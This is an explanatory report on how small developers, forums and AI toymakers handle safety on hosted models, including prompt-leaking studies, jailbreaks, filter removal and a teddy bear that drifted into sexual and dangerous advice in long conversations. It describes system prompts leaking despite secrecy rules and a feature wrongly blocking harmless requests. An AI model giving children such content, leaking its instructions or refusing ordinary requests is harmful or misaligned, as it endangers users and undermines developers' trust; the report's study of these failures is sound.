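A GPT failed if at least one of its five answers broke the rules, and the prompts deliberately asked for violations, which many end users never would. The figure therefore doesn't show how often GPTs broke the rules in ordinary use. But some GPTs that passed might have failed in a longer conversation or under pressure from a determined user, so Rodriguez and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. That is reasonable for the GPTs they tested if one accepts their longer versions of the rules, though OpenAI might read its own rules more leniently.

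The tests also used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations. Its current general usage policy still bans academic dishonesty but no longer mentions romantic companionship.

The team emailed its evidence to OpenAI. Five days later the company replied that it was interested and pointed the team to a public form for reporting GPTs. The form took one GPT at a time, which was impractical for hundreds of them. Over the next two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs disappeared from the store, including ones that gave sexual guidance to teenagers, simulated romantic partners, helped students cheat, generated research articles or assisted with malicious hacking.

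## What developers say they do about safety: surveys and interviews, 2024 to 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues tested what custom GPTs did but didn't ask the makers what they had intended. Other research teams have asked developers about safety directly, though most of those developers were professionals at companies.

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these studies and the closest to small developers. The researchers interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 and compared their answers with 874 recorded incidents. The developers had all built software on pre-trained models, which are models someone else has trained. These can include hosted models, but 11 of the interviewees were recruited through Hugging Face, a site where people share models to download. Several had fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on their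 own data. They could inspect and change things that someone using a model through an API cannot.

### What "safety" means to them

The interviewers began with an open question about AI safety. One developer talked about checking that answers were not offensive or against local law. Another mentioned privacy and hallucinations, the false statements that a language model presents as fact. A third worried about users jailbreaking the model (talking it out of its restrictions) or stealing data, and about racist replies, hallucinations and bugs in code copied from a model.

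Gao and colleagues conclude that developers consistently took "safety" to mean concrete faults in their own software. The interviewers influenced this somewhat by steering the conversation back to immediate technical harms when someone started talking about carbon emissions or a superintelligence replacing humans. The study therefore doesn't show how many developers worry about losing control of AI.

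Developers have good reasons to think about safety in this narrow way. Goh and colleagues, the Singapore government team, advise organisations to focus on present-day harms such as unqualified medical advice, because thinking about existential risk gives them little practical guidance. The parent with the homework helper, for example, can do something about a dangerous experiment or a leaked spreadsheet.

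Developers who think mainly about faults can miss problems that come from how people use a working application. Of the 16 interviewees, 13 raised harmful, biased or inappropriate output. Only six mentioned people relying on the software too much or using it for something it wasn't built for, and five mentioned deliberate misuse.

### Concerns and incidents

Survey respondents rated how important it was to address each concern, on a scale from 1 to 5. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. One incident can count under several concerns.

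| Concern | Interviewees who raised it, out of 16 | Average importance in the survey | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable behaviour, including hallucinations | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Bad or sensitive content in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
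| Bad or sensitive content in the original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unsafe storage or transfer of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |

Survey respondents rated every item as important, and only about a third of a point separates the top of the ranking from the bottom. Few people would say in a survey that data leaks don't matter. Harmful output was the most common concern among interviewees but ranked second to last in the survey.

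Gao and colleagues think developers pay too little attention to irresponsible use, which had the lowest score but figured in nearly a third of the incidents. This is plausible, although the incident database is an imperfect basis for comparison. A fifth of its incidents involved systems whose failure could kill someone or do serious damage, compared with about 9% of the survey respondents' projects. The database also depends on public reports, so it will include a self-driving car that runs a red light but may miss a chatbot that leaks one customer's address. Its low count for leaks therefore doesn't show that developers worry too much about privacy.

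The misuse figures are harder to dismiss. In a typical case, an employer let an automated system fire staff without anyone checking its decisions. Testing the system's answers might not have prevented this, because the employer also had to decide how much authority to give it.

### The safeguards they report

Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described some form of testing, the most common safeguard. Eleven repeatedly adjusted their model, prompts or system after finding faults. Seven filtered the model's inputs or outputs, and seven monitored them after release.

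Interviewees could mean very different amounts of work by "testing" or "filtering". One tested a model by picking some questions at random and reading the answers. Others combined automatic scoring with human review, or had a second model grade the replies. For filtering, one developer wrote text patterns to remove personal details, while another ran replies through Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by Meta.

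Developers rated these practices on a four-point scale from "I don't do this at all" to "I prioritise this as a critical task". Ensuring data quality scored 3.25, and security practices such as encryption scored 3.24. Testing for problems with the model's behaviour scored 3.22, while testing for misuse scored 2.94. Documentation averaged about 2.9. Collecting user feedback scored lowest, at 2.86, and 12.8% of respondents did not do it at all.

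Filtering and monitoring have no score because the survey left out practices that fewer than half the interviewees had mentioned, and each missed that threshold by one person. The omission is unfortunate because they are among the easiest safeguards to add to a hosted model.

Gao and colleagues found that developers did the least safety work at the start of projects. Only five interviewees described reading about a model's risks before using it, and three described working out who their users were and what might be sensitive for them. A small developer can't inspect a hosted model's training data, but can think about the users without spending money, and the parent, for example, already knows that the users are thirty children.

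Large companies also have gaps in their safeguards. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and surveyed others, including 182 who answered questions about building language models into products. Of these 182, 44.2% had tried setting up extensive guardrails (automatic checks around a model), and 36.4% had tried automatic alerts for problems. The guardrails included checks on the format of replies as well as on harmful content. Microsoft also supplies shared lists of blocked terms, so some teams may have had protection they didn't build themselves.

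People seem more willing to take precautions that require little effort. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) studied product managers who use generative AI and found that about 80% reported at least one responsible practice. Around 43% had taken a training course, and 38% had asked about a model's data or limitations. Most of the common practices were things one person could do quickly, such as giving a reply a "gut check" or keeping private data out of a chatbot.

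### Guidance, time and test data

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle fairness, privacy, safety and related matters. It found that awareness of these issues had risen since 2019 and that some companies had made testing and documentation routine. But more than 120 of the studies reported that people lacked the expertise or training for this work, and more than 120 reported that companies gave it a lower priority than other AI development.

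Vague instructions are one obstacle. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 79% agreed that unclear or missing policies made it harder to deal with failures. One interviewee's company had banned any "untrusted third-party library" without defining "untrusted", so the team sometimes had to decide for itself. Poor documentation of models and data tied with staff shortages as the highest-rated challenge, at 4.26 out of 5.

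Some large companies give their engineers much more direction. For *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, Parnin, Soares and colleagues interviewed 26 engineers who were adding AI assistants to products, 14 of them at Microsoft. One described a responsible AI assessment that took two weeks, compared with a day or two for a security or privacy review. The assessment began with dozens of pages of reading and a three-and-a-half-hour meeting with a coach. Another engineer said they couldn't ship until they had built an automatic test to show that the content filter caught hate, self-harm and violence, each with hundreds of subcategories.

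That is a heavy burden, but engineers learn from it what they have to do, and they can't launch until they have done it. Small developers have had no such check from OpenAI since it dropped its own review in 2022. Deng and colleagues also found that many practitioners first learned of these issues through company policies or European privacy law. A developer working alone has no employer's policy to learn from and may never have read the provider's.

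In Gao and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said staff shortages were a problem, and 74% said the same of a lack of money or time. One interviewee's company required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them. Another, in a small team, relied on a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office.

Testing takes money and time. An engineer who spoke to Parnin and colleagues put the cost at one or two cents per test. Another participant had to stop automating tests because of the cost, and ran only a small set by hand after large changes. Another engineer ran each test ten times and accepted seven passes, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

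Doing this with fifty questions would cost the parent $5 to $10, but reading all 500 replies at thirty seconds each would take about four hours. The parent would also have to write the questions. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 85% agreed that a lack of suitable benchmarks and metrics was a challenge. One interviewee complained, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." Goh and colleagues couldn't offer a general threshold either, and they warn that public test sets often don't resemble the questions or attacks an application will face.

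Microsoft's teams had trouble getting realistic questions too. About 42% of the respondents to Nahar and colleagues' survey said they depended heavily on synthetic test data, often written by a language model, because they had little access to real data. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees admitted testing for problems they had already seen and missing unexpected ones. A hobbyist with no users yet has few ways to do better, other than asking a few friends to try to break the application.

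### "Someone else's problem"

Half of the people Gao and colleagues interviewed relied on the companies behind their models, data or services to have taken precautions. One, an open-source developer, said many people choose Meta's models and "don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people at 12 organisations that supply or use language models. They found that people sometimes relied on trust in a company instead of examining its model. A product manager at a customer organisation attributed this trust to a long relationship with the supplier, then wondered whether it should be "trust but verify".

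Suppliers trusted their customers as well. An employee of one supplier said that staff let customers try early versions without checking that every tester knew the limitations, because they had no time and trusted the customer to explain them. A product manager at another point in the chain said people assumed a risk was "someone else's problem down the line", which left some problems unsolved. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to encourage trust. One governance officer told Balayn and colleagues that with the right frameworks, "we can sell trust as a value".

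Small developers can reasonably rely on the provider for some of their safety work, since none of them could repeat the safety training of a hosted model. But they would be wrong to assume that this training also covers the decisions left to them.

Even engineers with more resources can overestimate their protection. Nahar and colleagues describe one who counted three guardrails: the model's own training, the instructions in its prompt, and a filter on its input and output. The researchers regard only the filter as a real guardrail. This seems too strict, since training stops many harmful requests. But only the filter can catch a bad reply after the model has written it.

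*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports that many coding agents do most of the design and programming but leave the security review to a user who may not know how to do one.

### When nothing seems to be wrong

Developers get little feedback on safety unless they ask for it. Gao and colleagues suggest that engineers often don't consider collecting it part of their job. Several open-source developers released their software "as is" and rarely looked at users' comments afterwards.

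At larger companies, privacy rules can prevent developers from seeing how people use their products. An engineer told Parnin and colleagues that the team knew people often asked its assistant to explain things, but couldn't see what they wanted explained. Microsoft's teams had the same difficulty, which Nahar and colleagues call "no-eyes debugging". They could count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but few users gave either. The teams also used staged releases, a useful safeguard in which a small group tries each version before the public gets it.

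The parent has the opposite problem. The homework helper may store every conversation, so the parent could read them all, though doing so would intrude on the children's privacy. But nothing prompts the parent to look. In earlier studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, even companies often tackled bias only after outsiders had reported it. Outsiders are unlikely to report problems with an application for thirty children.

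Users complain about safeguards that obstruct them. One Microsoft team learned that its feature was blocking harmless requests after an annoyed customer wrote about it online. AI Dungeon's players complained much more loudly about Latitude's filter in 2021. A developer who judges a filter by complaints alone may therefore hear more about what it wrongly blocks than about what it misses, and loosen it.

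The surveys can't show which of these obstacles matters most. Ten of the 11 challenges in Gao and colleagues' study scored between 4.00 and 4.26 out of 5. The other, that preventing failures makes a system slower or less accurate, scored 3.72, so developers blamed the safeguards themselves less than they blamed a lack of people, knowledge or instructions.

### The missing hobbyists

None of these studies targeted hobbyists or students. Gao and colleagues recruited survey respondents through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants, and accepted only people employed in IT. For the interviews, they contacted 667 Hugging Face users, first those with paid accounts and then members of organisations, starting with the largest. Thirteen took part. The team added five people from its own network and discarded two unhelpful interviews, leaving 16. Of those 16 interviewees, nine listed a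 PhD as their degree, five worked for small organisations and one worked on open-source software.

The people in the other samples are even less like hobbyists. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people at Microsoft, and fewer than 3% responded. Parnin and colleagues recruited only engineers who spent at least 20 hours of their working week on AI features, which excludes anyone who builds only in the evenings. Deng and colleagues included only studies with participants from industry.

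Nearly all of this evidence is also self-reported. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, only two included controlled experiments. Parnin and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may describe what they think they ought to do. People who care about safety are probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it. Reported levels of testing and filtering are therefore likely to be higher than actual levels among small developers in general, though no study has measured the difference.

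The interviewee closest to a one-person firm used an AI service to polish emails to clients and posts for their business's website. They told Balayn and colleagues that they would have to take responsibility if the AI made a mistake, because "the big companies are probably gonna blame me". Their main precaution was to avoid using the service too much.

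## What developers tell one another in forums

Surveys have mostly missed hobbyists, but many ask one another for help in public. OpenAI's developer forum opened in February 2021 and had more than 700,000 users by June 2024, most of whom can't have posted a question. People who run AI models on their own computers meet in r/LocalLLaMA, a group on the discussion site Reddit. Other Reddit groups are for vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI model, without reading or fully understanding the code. Programmers argue about these topics on Hacker News and Slashdot, where readers comment on technology news. Many projects also have a server on Discord, a group-chat service. Discord conversations are harder to study because search engines don't index them and researchers normally have to join each server.

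Forum readers usually can't tell whether advice comes from a teenager or a bank's chief engineer, whereas amateur radio operators who give advice on the air must also give a call sign that anyone can look up.

### What people ask on OpenAI's forum

For *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers* (2024), Chen, Gao and colleagues collected 29,057 posts from the forum's sections on the API, prompting, custom GPTs and ChatGPT. They read a random sample of 2,364 by hand. Two annotators who had built on OpenAI's models developed categories from 70% of the sample, then sorted the other 30% separately to check whether they agreed. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (the measure allows for chance and has a maximum of 1). The researchers excluded posts that had little to do with development, such as complaints about logging in to ChatGPT.

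| Category | Share of problems | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 26.3% | How to fit a model into an application; what a token is |
| API | 22.9% | Error messages, settings, disappointing replies |
| Generation and understanding | 19.9% | Trouble with text, images, audio or fine-tuning |
| Non-functional properties | 15.4% | Cost, usage limits, policy, privacy |
| Plugins and custom GPTs | 12.1% | Connecting a GPT to an outside service |
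| Prompts | 3.4% | How to word an instruction |

Safety has no category of its own. The closest subcategories, both within the 15.4%, are regulation (3.0% of all problems) and security and privacy (1.5%). Some regulation questions came from people whose prompts had broken the content rules, but others were about whether developers could use the API commercially or sell the images it made. Under security and privacy, developers asked whether the files they uploaded were safe and how to handle API keys. Cost, rate limits and token limits together made up 8.8%.

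The categories describe programming problems, so some safety problems are counted under other headings. One developer's chatbot answered questions about schools. When a user asked about a particular student's curriculum, the chatbot picked a school at random and claimed the student went there. Chen and colleagues classed this as a problem of fitting a model into an application. They also left out the forum's Community section, where people share projects and might be more likely to discuss what those projects could do to users.

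A second study of the same forum, *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models* (Alam, Mittal and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. The researchers used software to group 26,474 questions into 17 topics, none of which was safety. GPT-4o then sorted a sample from each topic by type of question, and the researchers checked the results by hand. On average, 3.59% of a topic's questions were about "ethical and best practices", against 35.51% for troubleshooting. Weighting the topics by size barely changes the first figure. Since "best practices" can include ordinary coding standards, the share about safety is presumably smaller.

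These low figures are only weak evidence that developers don't care about safety. People go to a help forum when something has stopped working. A badly formed request produces an error message they can ask about, but a missing moderation filter does not. The same thing happened before hosted models were common. *Your Privacy is Your Responsibility* (2025) cites an earlier study in which Android developers on Reddit rarely discussed their users' personal data.

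Developers may also do most of their arguing outside question-and-answer sites. *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (2026) compared online comments about GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Of the comments about insecure suggestions, 54% came from Hacker News, 38% from Reddit, and only 7% from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

Someone who does ask a safety question on OpenAI's forum may not get much help. In Chen and colleagues' data, 54% of questions had fewer than three replies, and about 9% had an answer marked as accepted. The first reply took six to twelve days on average, depending on the section. A few very late replies probably inflate that average, but the science club could easily be using the helper before anyone answered the parent.

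### The deepfake project

The most detailed account of how members of a community think about responsibility comes from a study of an older project that didn't use a hosted model. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of a project that makes free software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. The interviewees included developers, moderators and users, and all were men.

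The project stated on its GitHub page that its leaders would not support non-consensual or illegal uses. On its Discord server, where more than 500 people were often online, anyone who discussed pornography faced an immediate ban. The concern about pornography was well founded, since a 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography.

Even so, many of those interviewed thought they could do little about misuse, or that it wasn't their responsibility. Some compared the face-swapping software to paint or Photoshop and said only the user was to blame for a bad picture. Others thought deepfakes were inevitable because the original code was already widely available and people would use a rival program. A few argued that more deepfakes would do good by teaching the public to distrust video.

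The licence was their most practical reason. The project used the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run, copy and change the software for any purpose. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) describes giving up control as "kind of the point" of such licences. The leaders therefore couldn't forbid a use they disliked. They had considered a filter to block pornography, but anyone could have deleted it from the code. Changing the licence would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. Widder and colleagues point out that one leader who regretted this loss of control had helped choose the licence.

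One participant made a good case that a filter would stop many people from making abusive videos, even if skilled programmers could remove it, because most of those people cared only about the result and had little interest in how the software worked. The project's leaders feared that users would instead move to an unfiltered copy with no rules or moderators.

Members who accepted some responsibility gave personal reasons. Several cared about consent, one asked himself whether he would show a video to his mother, and one professional followed the standards he had learned as a photojournalist. They could withhold only their own help. Moderators banned people who asked how to make pornography, though one leader admitted that people making it were "not going to tell us" what they were doing. Another leader sometimes saw signs of pornographic use in crash reports but ignored the signs because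 the reports helped him fix the software.

Outside pressure also mattered. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had made visitors log in to see it, and Discord had banned some members. One leader said the project made its public statements in response, and it adopted a code of conduct partly to get GitHub to lift its restriction. Like the hams, its members had sincere norms of their own and a powerful organisation to satisfy. The leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornography site and had apparently not been punished.

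A small developer on a hosted model has more control over how people use their software than these volunteers do. One participant noted that an app that processes pictures on its own server can filter them, because users never get the code. The parent controls the homework helper in the same way and can block a message or shut out a pupil. The parent could still call the helper "just a tool", but couldn't blame the licence for a lack of control.

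### Members who want fewer filters

r/LocalLLaMA is closer to today's hobbyists, although its members prefer models they can download. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted them by topic with software and closely read roughly 130 of the most discussed threads.

Forum members described the safety filters of hosted models as "paternalistic". One compared a model restricted for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted to set their own standards, and many used models that other members had retrained to refuse less, for purposes such as horror stories and erotic role-play. They also thought the risk of misuse was low because bad actors would exist with or without the models, though easier access could still make a difference.

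The case for removing filters is strongest when adults write fiction on their own computers. It is weaker for a developer who publishes an app, because the developer is then choosing for end users who may be children or may not know that a filter is missing. Forum posters don't always distinguish between the two situations.

Lee and colleagues describe forum members correcting one another, mostly about whether a model or tool works rather than how it might affect other people. When someone posted impressive test results, others asked whether the tests had been chosen to make the model look good, and the poster usually ran new tests or improved the model. Members also complained to toolmakers when updates broke older files.

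Some members chose local models for the benefit of others. One used a model in therapy work and ran it locally to protect patients' privacy. The study focused on busy threads, where the typical commenter wrote only once, so it may describe the group's liveliest arguments better than its ordinary members.

### Common advice and whom it protects

A forum thread can show that someone gave a piece of advice, and perhaps that others agreed, but not how many developers have heard the advice or follow it. For some of the norms below, the evidence is instead a study of what developers built, which is a better guide to their behaviour but doesn't show where they learned it.

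| Advice or attitude | Whom it mainly protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the API key out of code that users can see | The developer, from a stranger's charges | Forum questions; a study of chatbot plugins |
| Keep spending down | The developer | Forum questions |
| Run the moderation filter before the model sees a message | The developer's account, and sometimes end users | A thread on OpenAI's forum |
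| Put protective rules in the system prompt | Often the developer's own instructions | A study of leaked prompts |
| Add a label or disclaimer | The developer's reputation, and people who might be misled | Interviews with deepfake makers; a custom GPT's name |
| Ask for secure code and have a model check it | Developer and end users | A Slashdot thread |
| Don't vibe-code anything that handles passwords or sensitive data | End users | Interviews and online comments |
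| Treat filters as obstacles | Nobody; it gives the developer more freedom | The study of r/LocalLLaMA |

The advice about API keys is the most obviously motivated by money. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) describes a chatbot plugin that exposed site owners' keys by contacting OpenAI directly from each visitor's browser. The plugin was active on more than 130 websites in August 2024. On OpenAI's forum, the maker of a desktop program asked whether users could enter their own keys, which would also have made them pay for their own usage.

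Other posters asked how to use fewer tokens, and one wanted a breakdown of spending by key. These questions show that developers watch their bills, but not that they advise one another to set a spending cap.

Developers may run the moderation filter to protect their account or to protect the end user. The forum poster who warned that a flagged message could still reach the model was thinking of the account. Chen and colleagues recommend checking prompts with the filter to keep harmful content out, but this is their own advice and not a norm they found on the forum.

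System prompts show what developers actually wrote. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the applications tested on each platform revealed their system prompts. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction meant to prevent it, such as never to give anyone the instructions. One travel app's prompt contained the key to a mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt also got the key. The failed instructions were meant to protect the developer's work, unlike a rule about how to answer a distressed child.

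Disclaimers can help both the developer and the public. Hobbyists told Widder and colleagues that they labelled their best deepfakes as fake to get credit for their skill, and the labels also made the videos less likely to fool anyone. The custom GPT that called itself an expert had "not legal advice" in its name, but that disclaimer helped its users much less.

On 8 and 9 May 2026, Slashdot readers discussed what vibe coders should do about security in the thread *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, which followed a WIRED report on apps that strangers could open. One commenter predicted that people would now add "but make it secure" to their prompts and think the problem was solved. Another replied that general instructions such as "Do not make mistakes" were useless, but that naming particular flaws to avoid helped. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded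 Applications* supports a cautious version of this, since better prompting reduced the number of vulnerabilities in its tests but didn't eliminate them.

A third commenter had separate agents research, plan, write and test each change. A person approved the plan before any coding began, and up to three different models checked riskier changes for faults. The commenter said this last step "does actually catch bugs". Someone answered that the process was too complicated for "95% of the vibe coders", who would skip it because the program would still run without it. The percentage is a guess, but the reason is convincing. A scan built into the coding tool is simpler. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes one in the app builder Lovable that uses models to find problems and can fix them automatically.

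Much of the thread was about vibe coders rather than addressed to them, and one commenter thought they should go back to spreadsheets. A beginner would have had to read through a lot of contempt to find the useful advice.

*Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of interviews and online comments, found that vibe coders trusted the method less for riskier projects. Some warned against using it for safety-critical systems, passwords or sensitive data. These warnings are among the clearest examples of advice that mainly protects end users.

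### Whether self-interest spreads a norm

Advice might spread fastest when ignoring it hurts the developer. Forum questions about costs and limits were almost six times as common as those about security and privacy, which fits this idea. The deepfake project fits it too, since its leaders published their rules after search engines and websites had acted against the project.

Another possibility is that developers respond to the problems they can see, such as a bill or a rate-limit error, and miss those they can't, such as a stranger reading their users' data. The leaked prompts count somewhat against this explanation, because a developer gets no error message when a prompt leaks, yet about half of those whose prompts leaked had tried to prevent it. They seem to have been protecting something they valued, whether or not they would notice a leak.

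None of these studies followed a piece of advice over time, so they can't show how fast any of it spread. Self-interest also doesn't guarantee good practice. The owners of the 130 websites had good reason to protect their API keys, but many probably didn't know how the plugin worked.

Some people also look after others without an obvious benefit to themselves. Examples include the deepfake moderators who cared about consent, the vibe coders who warned against handling passwords, and the developer who defended OpenAI's rules on its forum after building a chatbot without a filter.

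RedAccess, a security firm that gains publicity from such findings, found the exposed apps discussed in the Slashdot thread. *When AI Meets the Web* also disclosed the weaknesses it found, as is normal practice among researchers. Neither is an example of hobbyists volunteering to check other hobbyists' work. RedAccess used ordinary Google and Bing searches, so a volunteer could do much the same. The harder part might be working out whom to tell, since an app's maker doesn't have to put a name or address on it.

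## AI toys, 2025 to 2026: a test of provider enforcement

An AI toy is a stuffed animal or small robot with a microphone and a speaker. It sends a child's words to a hosted model and plays the answer aloud. The companies that sell these toys are usually bigger than a hobbyist, because they have to make and ship goods, but they rent models through the same APIs. Their products are also much easier for outsiders to check than a small web app, because anyone with about $100 can buy a talking bear and test how it answers questions about dangerous objects, such as where to find knives.

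The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had long covered hazards such as choking and lead in its annual toy reports. The fortieth, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), added tests of AI toys. The team bought four, but one, a $97 robot, couldn't stay online long enough to test. The other three were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio, unrelated to xAI's model of the same name; and Miko 3, a $199 robot on wheels. Curio marketed its rocket for children as young as 3, and FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma.

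### Kumma on GPT-4o

The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence. In short exchanges on adult topics, all three toys tended to avoid the question or suggest asking a grown-up. Kumma revealed more than the others. Running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding that they should ask an adult for help.

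Kumma did worst in long conversations, which ran from ten minutes to an hour. In one, a researcher moved from a children's cartoon to dating and then mentioned "kink". The bear listed several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, it brought up sexual scenarios the researcher hadn't mentioned. OpenAI had warned in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

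Owners could also use a website to switch Kumma to another company's model, whose answers OpenAI could not control. When it ran on a model from Mistral, a French company, the bear explained step by step how to light a match, though it added that matches were for grown-ups.

Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask about fetishes the way the researchers did. They also present the answers as samples, because the same question could get a different answer next time. The report therefore doesn't show how often Kumma failed. Its answers about knives are harder to excuse, because a four-year-old could ask about knives in one short sentence.

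The other two toys suggest that much depends on the toymaker. Curio's privacy terms name OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its toy, Grok, may have run on a model related to Kumma's. Yet Grok kept to its limits in long conversations and wouldn't discuss weapons even in a pretend game about Norse warriors. Miko 3 normally kept nothing from one question to the next. This made it dull to talk to, but gave conversations little chance to drift. The parent could give the homework helper the same short memory at no cost. Testing the helper with fifty separate questions would probably miss a fault like Kumma's.

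### Suspended, then back on sale

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for breaking its policies. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. By 19 November FoloToy had withdrawn its whole range of AI toys. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company was conducting an internal safety audit, as CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) reports.

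On 24 November FoloToy announced that it was resuming sales after an audit it described as "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement". It said it had upgraded its content filters, and it pointed out that it was the only one of the three companies in PIRG's report to suspend sales, according to MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice*. The other two companies' toys had done better in PIRG's tests.

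Reports disagree about which model the relaunched bear used. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, an AFP story, cites FoloToy's website as saying Kumma now ran on Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. MustShareNews found the same statement. But Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quotes the website as saying the toys were "powered by GPT-4o". Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, in the menu where owners chose a model.

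AFP therefore seems to have been right about what the website said. But all four accounts rely on FoloToy's own pages, which may have been out of date or wrong. A shopper had no way to see where the bear sent a child's words.

Landymore reported in a headline that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access, though neither company had answered when asked. OpenAI probably hadn't restored it. According to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI told PIRG in March 2026 that FoloToy still had no access, and OpenAI should know the state of its own accounts. FoloToy was still listing GPT-5.1 at the time. It may have lied, opened a new account under another name, used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, or gone through a gateway.

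Kumma got better, whichever model it uses. PIRG found in December 2025 that the bear no longer discussed kinks or explained how to light a match. In tests for PIRG's 2026 report, it cut off inappropriate conversations even when they were long. FoloToy had lost less than two weeks of sales, but the suspension or the publicity may still have prompted the improvement. A newer model could also have helped.

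### Who may build for children

Providers set a minimum age for their own chatbots and separate rules for developers. The table shows both as of March 2026. Its sources are Landymore, NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*, and NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of another NBC report. Anthropic's November 2026 usage policy keeps the conditions shown.

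| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | What developers may build for children | What it asked PIRG at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Products that keep minors safe and away from unsuitable content | Nothing substantive |
| Google | 13 | Nothing aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them | Nothing substantive |
| Anthropic | 18 | Products with age-appropriate safeguards and a notice that they use AI | The intended use, and whether the product was for minors |
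| xAI | 13 | Business terms don't repeat the age limit | Nothing substantive |
| Meta | 13 | Press reports on PIRG's study mention no rule | Nothing substantive |

Google's rule is the strictest. The homework helper would break Google's terms however carefully the parent built it, because its users are children.

OpenAI's position is harder to work out. It told PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. But it also referred PIRG to a policy that requires developers to "keep minors safe", and Landymore reports that it still allows several makers of children's toys to use its models. The science club may well include eleven-year-olds, so the parent might read OpenAI's policies for an hour and still not know whether the helper is allowed.

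Anthropic sets the highest minimum age for its own chatbot because it considers young people more likely to have bad experiences. It lets developers serve children if they follow supplementary guidelines, but NBC's reporters found that developers who signed up as individuals rather than organisations were never shown these guidelines. A hobbyist would normally sign up as an individual and so miss them.

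A provider can reasonably allow younger users in an outside product than in its own chatbot, because a developer can restrict the model to a few subjects or add filters that a general chatbot lacks. Murray and colleagues mention a study in which a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. Google's rule would exclude a tutor like that along with Kumma. OpenAI's rule allows both, and the company relies on the developer to make the product safe.

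### Fifteen minutes to a teddy bear

PIRG's next study, "Not for Kids. Found in Toys.", examined what a toymaker has to tell a provider before getting access to a model. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published their account of the study on 2 March 2026, according to *AI chatbots aren't for kids*, a letter from PIRG's president (Park, 2026).

They applied for developer access at the five companies in the table. Da Costa's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that they used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", though the article also repeats dubious health claims about wireless toys. Most of the companies asked only for an email address, a credit card and a ticked box accepting the terms. The name alone should have prompted questions from anyone reviewing the applications.

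PIRG then built chatbots that simulated a children's teddy bear on the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each in less than 15 minutes. Neither Anthropic's questions nor Google's ban on products for children prevented this. The questions may still be worth asking, because the answers give the provider a record. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children.

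The exercise tested access, so it doesn't show how the three bears would have behaved after an hour with a child, or whether a provider would have stopped them once real conversations began.

Kumma might have passed the filmed test in OpenAI's old application review, because the video could last only two minutes per feature and the bear usually tried to change the subject early in a conversation. But OpenAI could still have rejected it for being an open-ended chatbot.

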